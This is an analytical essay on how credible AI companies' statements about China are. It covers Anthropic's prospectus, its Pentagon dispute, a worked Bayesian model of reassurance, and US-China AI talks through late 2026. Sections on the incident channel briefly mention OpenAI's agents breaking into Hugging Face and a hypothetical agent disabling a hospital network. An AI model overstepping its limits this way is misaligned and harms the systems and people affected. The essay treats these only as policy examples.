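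In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might turn to models built in their own countries, a warning similar to Nvidia's about Huawei. Anthropic could support controls on chips for China and still oppose a ban on its own sales to everyone abroad, but the episode showed that the costs Nvidia describes are real.

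### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus shows that its security and commercial motives overlap closely. In public, the company has presented distillation mainly as a danger to safety and national security, but Zhou reports that it also told investors copying could make its models less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper products. Chinese open-weight models already compete on price, because customers can run them without paying Anthropic. A developer worried only about cheap competitors would make much the same complaint about distillation as one also worried about security.

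The prospectus also differs in emphasis from Amodei's September essay on pacing, which cited AI systems that help build their successors as a reason to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as making the use of AI to help build its successors the core of the business plan, and as showing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so its account of the business plan deserves at least as much weight as the essay.

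The two documents don't contradict each other outright. Amodei never offered to slow down alone, and thezvi finds the same condition in the prospectus, where Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but makes the rest of the pacing plan depend on the whole industry taking part. Admitting the evaluators is therefore the only part of the plan that has required Anthropic to give up much so far. Amodei's call for a slowdown would be better evidence of sincerity if he had said what Anthropic would give up when its competitors refused.

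### The dispute with the Pentagon

The strongest evidence of Anthropic's sincerity is its dispute with the Pentagon, which began over limits on military use of Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall they began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

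On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

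Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a risk, and his department afterwards kept negotiating with it.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court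 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the request. While it was pending, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

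The contract alone was a small loss. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and at that rate the contract's $100 million a year is about 0.3% of revenue. But Hegseth had also threatened to cut Anthropic off from the whole government and its partners, so Amodei knew the likely penalty when he refused. Anthropic puts the lost business in the billions, Adevărul reports, though no court has confirmed that figure. In April the appeals court had called the risk "relatively contained", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

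The Pentagon's case doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement by a think tank close to Trump, argues that a vendor which keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure whether they can rely on their tools. A government could reasonably decline to buy Claude for that reason, but barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went much further.

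The refusal is weaker evidence about Anthropic's view of China. By January 2026 the company's rules for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Lin also found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A Chinese official could therefore believe that Anthropic stood by its principles to its own detriment and still expect the American military to use Claude against China.

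Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He was bargaining at the time, so his remark doesn't establish what OpenAI or Google had said in private. Nvidia has opposed the US government openly and for longer, but over rules that cut its sales, and a company's opposition to its own government is good evidence of principle only when it hurts the company.

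### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means companies shape rules for their own benefit instead of the public's. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom the Global Times quoted against Amodei, accused him of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Nvidia had accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition. The Internet Governance Project wrote that OpenAI wanted to become a "national champion, promoted and protected by the state", and that it had used the Chinese threat to argue against more than 780 state-level measures on AI.

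OpenAI was asking for fewer rules for itself and more for its Chinese competitors. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing, by contrast, would bind Anthropic too. But a rule that binds everyone can still favor big companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate, but 40% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. An exemption for small developers would remove most of this advantage.

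Palihapitiya's charge is more convincing about chip controls than about testing, because the controls restrict other companies and may leave more chips for Anthropic. It is less convincing about open-source AI, because Anthropic's requests on chips, remote access and distillation would not forbid anyone from publishing a model's weights, though they would probably leave users with fewer strong Chinese models to download.

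Amodei answered an early version of the charge in 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The council's president told him that a cynic would describe Anthropic's mission as marketing. Amodei replied with examples of the company putting its mission ahead of commercial gain. Anthropic had delayed its first Claude model by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and had spent years studying the inner workings of AI models before this research had any commercial value.

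These are good answers to the claim that Anthropic cares about safety only as a selling point. They don't address China, because a company can sincerely fear that its own model will help a terrorist and still exaggerate the danger from a Chinese competitor.

Anthropic's warnings about AI have also helped its opponents. In November 2026, a pro-Trump think tank cited Anthropic's statements about the threats that frontier models pose when it asked the appeals court not to rehear the company's case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Liu Shaoshan told the Global Times that such warnings make an AI company look strategically important. A warning that attracts investors may also give the government a reason to restrict the company.

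According to Zhou, Anthropic told investors that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. If Anthropic expected to control those rules, it would presumably see them as an advantage. But companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so this warning is weak evidence either way.

### Why the tests rarely settle the matter

Safety and profit often require the same conduct. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage AI risks could hurt its brand and finances. A company that cared only about money would therefore still test its models. An AI company's executives may not know which motive mattered more in a given decision.

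Sincere beliefs can also be profitable. Someone who thinks AI will decide which countries are powerful has good reason to found an AI company, and investors who agree will fund it. Anthropic's founders have unusual freedom to act on their beliefs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders could not easily force Amodei to sell to China. But their voting control doesn't show what they believe, and they also profit when the company does well.

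A self-interested claim can still be true. The U.S. Army and Navy's forecasts of Soviet missiles suited their budget interests and were still the most accurate. Nvidia could be right that export controls strengthen Huawei, and Anthropic could be right that chip sales help the Chinese military. A company can also make a real sacrifice for a belief that is mistaken.

The most useful of the five tests is whether outsiders can check the evidence, because it bears on the claim itself. Outsiders can test Anthropic's report about R1 and biological weapons, whatever the company hoped to gain by publishing it. They can't test the distillation charge in the same way, so they have to rely more on their opinion of the company.

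### Chinese denials

Chinese denials do no better on these tests. The Commerce Ministry lost nothing by calling the distillation accusations baseless, and Moonshot had a commercial interest in denying that Kimi K3's gains came from copying. The ministry's own accusation against unnamed American companies is no easier to check than Anthropic's account records.

Beijing's position also depends on who benefits. The Foreign Ministry called American limits on rented computing power "economic coercion", yet China has restricted its own rare earth exports. Chinese officials could say they were retaliating. That may be a fair defense, but it means they object only to export controls aimed at China.

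Statements are more informative when they are awkward for the speaker. Examples include Chinese executives' admissions about the chip shortage and the papers in which Chinese researchers named the American models they had used. Outsiders can also test some of the claims of Chinese developers that release their models' weights, though they can learn little from the weights about where the training data came from.

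No Chinese developer appears to have publicly refused its own military as Anthropic did, but that is weak evidence of what Chinese executives believe. A company that expects punishment for dissent will probably keep quiet whether or not it agrees with the government. Alibaba can challenge its Pentagon listing in an American court, but suing the Chinese military would be far riskier. Silence may become harder to interpret in the United States as well. Lin found that the government's measures against Anthropic had chilled speech, so other American developers may now not voice their objections.

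## How a foreign government could weigh disclosures against advocacy

Chinese officials can rarely determine why an American company makes a statement, but they must still decide how much it should change their view of the United States. A calculation based loosely on Kydd's models of reassurance shows how safety disclosures and advocacy could combine to affect that view. Kydd defines trust as one side's estimate of the probability that the other would rather reciprocate cooperation than exploit it. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

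### A worked example

Suppose Beijing is deciding whether to hold back an AI hacking system that its military wants. If Washington would hold back too, Beijing values the result at 3. If Washington would use the delay to get ahead, Beijing loses 2. Building the system is worth 0. If *p* is Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington would reciprocate, the expected value of restraint is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.40. Beijing initially puts *p* at 0.30, so restraint has an expected value of −0.5 and it builds the system.

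Now suppose an American developer publishes a detailed safety disclosure, and that the chance of seeing one is 80% if Washington would reciprocate and 40% if it would not. In 100 cases that look the same to Beijing at the start, Washington would reciprocate in 30, and 24 of those produce a disclosure. It would not reciprocate in the other 70, and 28 of those produce one. Once Beijing has seen the disclosure, the probability that Washington would reciprocate is 24 out of 52, or 0.46, which is enough for Beijing to hold back.

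The same developer then tells Congress that America needs a longer lead over China. Suppose the chance of hearing this is 40% if Washington would reciprocate and 50% if it would not. The first chance divided by the second, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.8 for this speech, compared with 2 for the disclosure. Taking 40% of the 24 cases and 50% of the 28 leaves 9.6 and 14, so the probability that Washington would reciprocate is 0.41, barely enough for restraint. A harsher speech with a ratio of 0.5 would return the probability to 0.30, where it stood before Beijing saw the disclosure.

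Advocacy can also make the disclosure weaker evidence of American intentions. If the speech convinces officials that the developer publishes safety reports mainly to win customers, they will expect such reports whatever Washington intends. Suppose they treat the disclosure as only 1.2 times as likely to come from a side that would reciprocate as from one that would not. If they inferred nothing about American intentions from the speech itself, the probability of reciprocation would rise only to 0.34. If they also counted the milder speech as evidence, it would fall to 0.29, slightly below where it started.

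| What Beijing takes into account | Disclosure ratio | Advocacy ratio | Probability of reciprocation | Expected value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | None | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Disclosure | 2 | None | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Disclosure and milder speech | 2 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Disclosure and harsher speech | 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Doubted disclosure | 1.2 | None | 0.34 | −0.30 |
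| Doubted disclosure and milder speech | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.29 | −0.54 |

With these figures, doubt about the disclosure lowers the probability more than the milder speech does directly. The speech alone lowers it from 0.46 to 0.41, and the doubt alone lowers it to 0.34.

Advocacy changes Beijing's decision only when that decision is close. A government that starts between 0.25 and 0.40 would hold back after the disclosure alone, but not after both the disclosure and the harsher speech. Below 0.25, it would not hold back even if it heard only the disclosure, and above 0.40 it would hold back even after hearing both.

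### Why the two may not cancel

A government could estimate American competence and American intent separately, whereas the example treats the disclosure and the speech as evidence about the same thing. System cards mostly inform the estimate of competence, and calls for a longer lead inform the estimate of intent. Beijing might then agree to exchange warnings about accidents but refuse to give up a weapon. If disclosures reveal little about intent, a ratio of 2 is probably too high, and advocacy has less reassurance to undo.

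Advocacy is also weak evidence when everyone expects it, as Arbatov did when he compared the Pentagon's yearly warnings to cherry blossoms. Suppose Beijing thinks an American developer would call for a longer lead with 90% probability if Washington would reciprocate and 95% if it would not. Hearing the call would lower Beijing's estimate of the probability that Washington would reciprocate only from 0.46 to 0.45. Silence would be more informative, because it would be twice as likely if Washington would reciprocate as if it would not. Repetition adds little to either advocacy or disclosures, since five speeches in which one executive makes the same argument are not five independent pieces of evidence, and neither are five system cards written to the same template.

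An AI company might not speak for its government. An official who takes this view can discount Amodei's essays as private opinion, but should then also discount Anthropic's system cards as evidence of American intentions. Companies also lobby, however, and a speech that helps persuade Congress to restrict chip exports harms China even if it didn't reflect official thinking at the time. A system card has no comparable effect on American policy.

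The losses in the example may change as well. Amodei's comparison of a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines might convince Beijing that misplaced trust would be ruinous, even if it doesn't change Beijing's view of American intentions. If the loss from exploited restraint is 4 instead of 2, Beijing needs a probability of 0.57 that its restraint won't be exploited before it holds back, and the disclosure no longer raises its estimate that far. Jervis had this harm in mind when he advised states to play down what they could gain from exploitation.

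### Sincere hostility and self-interest

Chinese commentators disagree about whether Anthropic believes what it says about China, and both views damage trust, but in different ways. The account affiliated with the state broadcaster presented the company as sincere, while experts in the Global Times attributed its statements to commercial motives.

An official who thinks the company is sincere can keep believing its safety reports, but will also take its hostility seriously. With ratios of 2 for the disclosure and 0.5 for the advocacy, this official ends at a probability of 0.30. An official who thinks the company will say whatever sells its models lowers the disclosure's ratio to 1.2. But that official should also discount the advocacy, since a sales pitch is weak evidence of Washington's plans. If the advocacy ratio is 0.95, this official ends at 0.33.

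The two officials' estimates are close, but different things would change them. If outside inspectors confirmed the disclosure and restored its ratio to 2, the official who suspected a sales pitch would move up to 0.45 and favor restraint. The official who believed the hostility was real would stay at 0.30, because that official never doubted the report. That estimate would change only if the company wanted something different for China or its influence grew or shrank.

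Evidence that a company means what it says can hurt it abroad. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use makes both its safety reports and its views on China more credible. A reader who thought Amodei attacked chip sales to impress Washington would have to reconsider after he defied the Pentagon at great expense.

Some critics treat the disclosures as marketing and the hostility as genuine. That gives ratios of 1.2 and 0.5 respectively and a probability of 0.20, the worst result. This position is not quite contradictory, because a company can profit from a hostility it really feels. But a critic who assumes the worst explanation for each statement separately will be more pessimistic than the evidence warrants.

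### Experiments on reading signals

Real people don't revise their beliefs as neatly as the official in the example. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates. A computer paired the players at random and assigned each one a type, benign or hostile. Benign players earned most when both players cooperated, and hostile players earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Players knew their own type but not their partner's. They knew only the odds that their partner was benign, which ranged from one in three to two in three.

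Each pair played two rounds and guessed their partner's type in between. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much. Kydd's theory predicts that reassurance works best when the first stakes are moderate, because hostile players will also cooperate at very low stakes to exploit their partner later, and benign players are afraid to cooperate at very high ones. There should always be some level in between at which only benign players will cooperate, however little the two sides trust each other at first.

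The results went in the direction the theory predicts. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, and players trusted a partner more after a costlier move. But the effects were much smaller than the model predicts. Averaged across all levels of initial trust, pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round little more than 40% of the time, even at the stakes that produced the most cooperation. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, close to Beijing's 0.30 in the example, these pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at moderate stakes.

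Many players were too pessimistic. In conditions where benign players would have earned more by cooperating, 43% of their first moves were uncooperative. When a partner cooperated, players who had not done so themselves raised their trust by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for players who had. The players were students competing for at most two dollars a round, and Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers may reason better. Even so, the results suggest that a government which distrusts the United States would be less reassured by a good disclosure than the arithmetic would justify.

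People may also take bad news more seriously than good. In a survey experiment in *Quick on the Draw*, mobilizing a small part of an army was enough to convince people of aggressive intent, but withdrawing even a large part did not convince them of conciliatory intent. *Quick on the Draw* presents this as an American bias, so Chinese officials may not share it. If they do, they could give one hostile paragraph more weight than a long and careful safety report.

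In *The Price of Peace*, a study of motivated reasoning, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) found that people's existing beliefs shaped how they interpreted costly signals. Safety disclosures may therefore have the least effect on the officials who most need reassurance, while giving officials who already favor cooperation another reason to pursue it.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

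Archival research provides a check on the experiments. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 documents to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders and intelligence agencies relied on different evidence.

Leaders interpreted both costly signals and cheap talk through their own theories and vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, which Hitler could give whether or not he meant them. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped him see Soviet concessions as genuine, while his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same concessions and did not change his mind. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still regarded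 the Soviet Union as merely opportunistic after it invaded Afghanistan.

Intelligence agencies mostly inferred a country's intentions from its military strength. In April 1938, the British chiefs of staff estimated from the German army's rate of growth that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Agencies could also defer to a leader's personal knowledge. Carter's intelligence chief, Stansfield Turner, recalled having to allow that the president, who had met Leonid Brezhnev, might understand him better.

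If Chinese institutions work similarly, an intelligence analyst would estimate the threat from the parts of a system card that measure hacking ability. A senior leader would be more likely to remember Amodei's line about nuclear weapons and North Korea than anything in a 244-page document. Both would focus on the alarming material. But the leaders Yarhi-Milo studied were forming impressions of other leaders, so a company executive would probably matter less. All her cases also involve democracies judging dictatorships, because dictatorships' records were too sparse, so applying her findings to Beijing is an educated guess.

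### What companies could change, and at what cost

Disclosures that outsiders can check would help most with readers who suspect they are marketing. A developer could let testers whom Beijing has some reason to trust, such as a university group in Singapore, rerun a sample of its safety tests and publish the results without the developer's approval. Anthropic would have to make sure its ownership rule did not exclude these testers, and any developer that secretly gives worse answers to suspected distillers would have to exempt the testers from that practice. The checks would take staff time, risk a leak or an embarrassing result, and probably draw criticism from Congress. The developer should let testers check its safeguards before its models' most dangerous skills, because confirming how well a model can hack would also confirm a threat.

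Sharing software flaws would be better evidence of intentions. Anthropic left Chinese security companies out of Glasswing, but a developer could warn American and Chinese defenders at the same time about flaws in software both countries use. If Washington planned to attack China through those flaws, it would probably try to stop the company, because it could no longer use them once they were fixed. Its consent would therefore give Beijing some evidence about Washington's intentions too. However, Chinese agencies could use the flaws to attack American systems before anyone had fixed them. Kydd's reasoning suggests starting with a few moderately important flaws, valuable enough that a hostile side would want to keep them secret but not so valuable that one betrayal would be a disaster.

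Conditional offers would address the complaint that American restrictions continue whatever China does. A company can make promises only about its own sales and lobbying, but those promises would still have some value. Anthropic could offer Claude to Chinese-owned hospitals that accept audits. It could also promise to support easier access to rented computing power for Chinese developers that publish tests for dangerous capabilities and admit inspectors. Anthropic would give up some freedom to ask for tighter controls later, and would annoy its allies in Congress who want permanent controls.

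The formal model in *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* points to another drawback. The more reliably a state rewards cooperation, the more reason a hostile rival has to cooperate, so the cooperation reveals less about the rival's intentions. A Chinese developer that admitted inspectors in order to get computing power would mainly have shown that it wanted computing power. The exchange could still be worthwhile, since the inspections would be useful whatever the developer's motives.

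The easiest change is to use more precise wording. OpenAI could have written that Chinese authorities can demand the data DeepSeek holds, instead of calling the company state-controlled. Amodei could replace a lead "as large as possible" with a lead of a specific number of months, and promise what Anthropic would do once America had it. Both statements would lose some force in Washington, where alarm about China gets attention, and critics could hold Anthropic to the number.

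Chinese readers should give a company little credit for toning down its language, since any company can do that. Removing a hostile phrase may still do more good than adding a friendly one, if officials in Beijing notice bad news as readily as the Americans in *Quick on the Draw* did. But removing the phrase would do little for an official who already thinks Anthropic is sincerely hostile and sees it asking for the same chip controls.

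## What Washington and Beijing did while the rhetoric continued

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, and their negotiators held a first session in September. This suggests that hostile statements by American companies don't make reassurance impossible. If they did, Chinese officials might have refused to discuss AI with Washington, or at least cited the statements as an obstacle.

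Talks are an imperfect test, because governments can talk without trusting each other, as Arbatov expected Moscow and Washington to do. We also can't know whether talks would have started sooner or gone further if Altman and Amodei had never mentioned China. But officials gave reasons for some of their decisions, and those reasons show which American actions they were willing to complain about in public.

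### From Geneva to the May 2026 agreement

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI on May 14, 2024, in Geneva. China said it was willing to coordinate on AI governance but objected to Washington's restrictions on its AI sector, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report based on China's state radio. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

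The gap in talks overlaps with OpenAI's attack on DeepSeek and Anthropic's first campaign for chip controls, so the timing alone can't rule out that the companies' rhetoric contributed to it. But President Trump also escalated a trade war with China in 2025, which is a much more obvious reason why the two governments didn't hold friendly talks about technology. The companies had not softened their language when the talks resumed.

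Trump and Xi agreed to the new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. On May 14, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" for AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The same day, Anthropic published its paper urging Washington to lock in a lead over China. The paper does not seem to have delayed the agreement, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the following week.

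Anthropic may have helped the talks along by accident. A month earlier, it had withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, which, according to TAG24, highlighted a danger that concerned both leaders. A safety disclosure can give rivals a reason to talk by alarming them, even if it reassures neither. But no official appears to have credited Anthropic with this.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested that keeping chip exports out of the dialogue might improve the atmosphere. He was worried about a dispute between the governments, which would have existed even if no AI company had published essays about China.

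### The September session and summit

The clearest case of a company affecting the diplomacy came just before the first session, when Yuyuantantian, the state broadcaster's account, attacked Anthropic in its August post on conditions for talks. The distillation advisory, Amodei's essay on pacing and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun's complaint about "fearmongering" all followed within one week in September.

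Despite the rhetoric, trade negotiators met in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23 and held the first session of the AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the dialogue as part of their wider trade consultations. Both governments therefore have a reason to keep talking about AI while they want a trade deal, but a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt the AI talks.

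Xi then visited Washington for three days. The governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents, hold another dialogue in November and extend their trade truce by two months. On September 28, two weeks after his remark about fearmongering, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The spokesman's attack on an American executive's essay evidently did not keep him from welcoming talks with the US government.

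Trump was less enthusiastic about cooperation. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead of China, perhaps a year and a half. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added.

Trump thus believed the United States already had about the lead that Amodei wanted, but he treated it as something to protect rather than as time to work on safety. His remark supports Zilan Qian's worry that a wider lead would not make Americans more willing to slow down.

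### What the incident channel would need from companies

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

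Suppose an American company's AI agent disables a hospital network in Chengdu. The company would first have to notice and tell its own government. American officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report and, if so, warn Beijing before Chinese officials mistook it for a deliberate attack. Triolo pointed out that both governments would need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents, and an agreed threshold for passing those reports to each other.

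A channel for reporting AI accidents would require Chinese officials to believe only that American companies report them promptly and truthfully. OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face attack is better preparation for such a channel than a promise of good intentions.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow, because China was near enough to the AI frontier to believe it could catch up. He still thought dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure. On his account, the obstacle is the competition itself, so milder rhetoric from companies would not remove it.

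The channel is also weak evidence that either government felt reassured. Neither gave up chips, models or military plans to set it up, and if anything, a government needs a way to tell accidents from attacks more when it deeply distrusts its rival.

### The Center for American Progress's proposals

Before the September session, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, had argued for a more ambitious agenda. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed that the governments discuss the danger of humans losing control of advanced AI and start considering how to slow its development. It appealed to self-interest, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party would fear nationwide chaos caused by a rogue AI, and would probably think an American company racing its competitors was the most likely source. Beijing would then want to know what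 American developers were doing about safety, whether or not it trusted them.

This is an inference about Chinese leaders, although Xi had called in July for AI to remain under human control. The think tank recommended opening the session with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, with time for questions from the Chinese side. It also made five proposals, which had mixed results.

| Proposal | Public result by early December 2026 |
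|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | The governments agreed on an incident channel |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | No sign of one |
| Regular working group meetings on pacing | The governments planned another dialogue, but not specifically on pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | No sign of one, though Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods |
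| A joint presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | No sign of one; Xi spoke of human control and Trump ruled out slowing down |

Of the proposals, the governments came closest to adopting the red phone, but that doesn't show that the think tank persuaded them. The companies and researchers at the 2023 workshop had already suggested crisis hotlines, and Bessent had been talking about a protocol since May. The proposals that would have committed either country to slow down made the least progress.

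The August post attacking Anthropic called for keeping any "genuine security threat" separate from commercial competition. The Center for American Progress treated this as a reasonable starting point for negotiations instead of dismissing the post as propaganda. It also thought Washington had mostly met the post's other demand, that American rules bind American companies. The government had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but not Chinese open-weight models, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

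That answer would only partly satisfy Beijing. Chinese officials could see that the US government had delayed some American models, but they couldn't read the rules it applied because the federal testing framework was not public.

Yuyuantantian became more hopeful after the first session. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* said the prospects for cooperation had improved over the previous few months, and named three subjects for the November talks. The first was how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. The second was which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include and what the penalty for not reporting should be. The third was bringing more countries into the discussion.

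### China's draft export rules

On October 16, China's commerce ministry published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licenses for the other 26. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that the ministry allowed about a month for comments but required companies to start registering exports of all 40 immediately. No earlier revision of the list had combined a draft with such a requirement.

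For AI, the draft covers a large model's core technology, including its weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and training methods. A developer would need a license if its model met any one of three conditions:

- Training it took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's ten best in public evaluations, which could measure anything from overall performance to safety or training efficiency.

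By October 20, no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first condition. The largest had used about a fifth of the computing it requires. Four Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, met the second. The third is the hardest to predict, because rankings differ and a small model could qualify by doing well on a single measure.

Other controls cover chip design, memory chips, AI agents, training data and cyber capabilities. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, so it would not apply to the weights of R1 or K3. It is less clear whether publishing the weights of a new model would count as exporting it. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

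ChinaTalk explains the controls as a way to protect intellectual property and state security. It quotes published answers in which ministry officials said they had referred to international practice. The computing threshold matches one the Biden administration used in 2023. Neither ChinaTalk's explanation nor the quoted answers cite Amodei's essay, Anthropic's sales ban or the distillation accusations.

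An acquisition by one American company does seem to have influenced the draft. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later forced the companies to reverse the deal. The draft would require registration when control of a Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner, even if the developer has moved abroad. Beijing was responding to the acquisition in that case, which could have caused the same concern even if Meta had said nothing about China.

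For years, the ministry had been adding technologies in which China is strong to the list, and it had its own reasons to treat leading models the same way. So the rest of the draft may not have been retaliation for the distillation advisory, even though the advisory had come out five weeks earlier. The draft can't have been a response to the November chip rule, which came a month later.

The draft could still make reassurance harder. If Beijing refused licenses for the best new open-weight models, foreign researchers could not download and test them and would have to rely more on what Chinese companies chose to disclose.

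### The meeting in Shenzhen

By November, chips were the main dispute. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release as part of the dialogue. Official talks would then cover a subject close to that of the companies' system cards. Six days later, the administration issued its rule on chips and rented computing power, and the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

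Trump and Xi nevertheless met on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He also told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. In its account of the meeting, Beijing promised more cooperation on AI but did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the trade truce, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

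Chinese officials had strong reasons to stay friendly. The truce was due to expire on January 10, 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that Beijing needed to stop further export controls. Beijing would therefore probably have kept talking however insulting it found Amodei's rhetoric.

The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes it ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI). China's foreign ministry referred only to human control of AI in general, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti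 nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese negotiators were hearing much the same argument from the head of the American delegation as from Anthropic, so quieter companies would have made little difference to what they heard.

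### The missing November session

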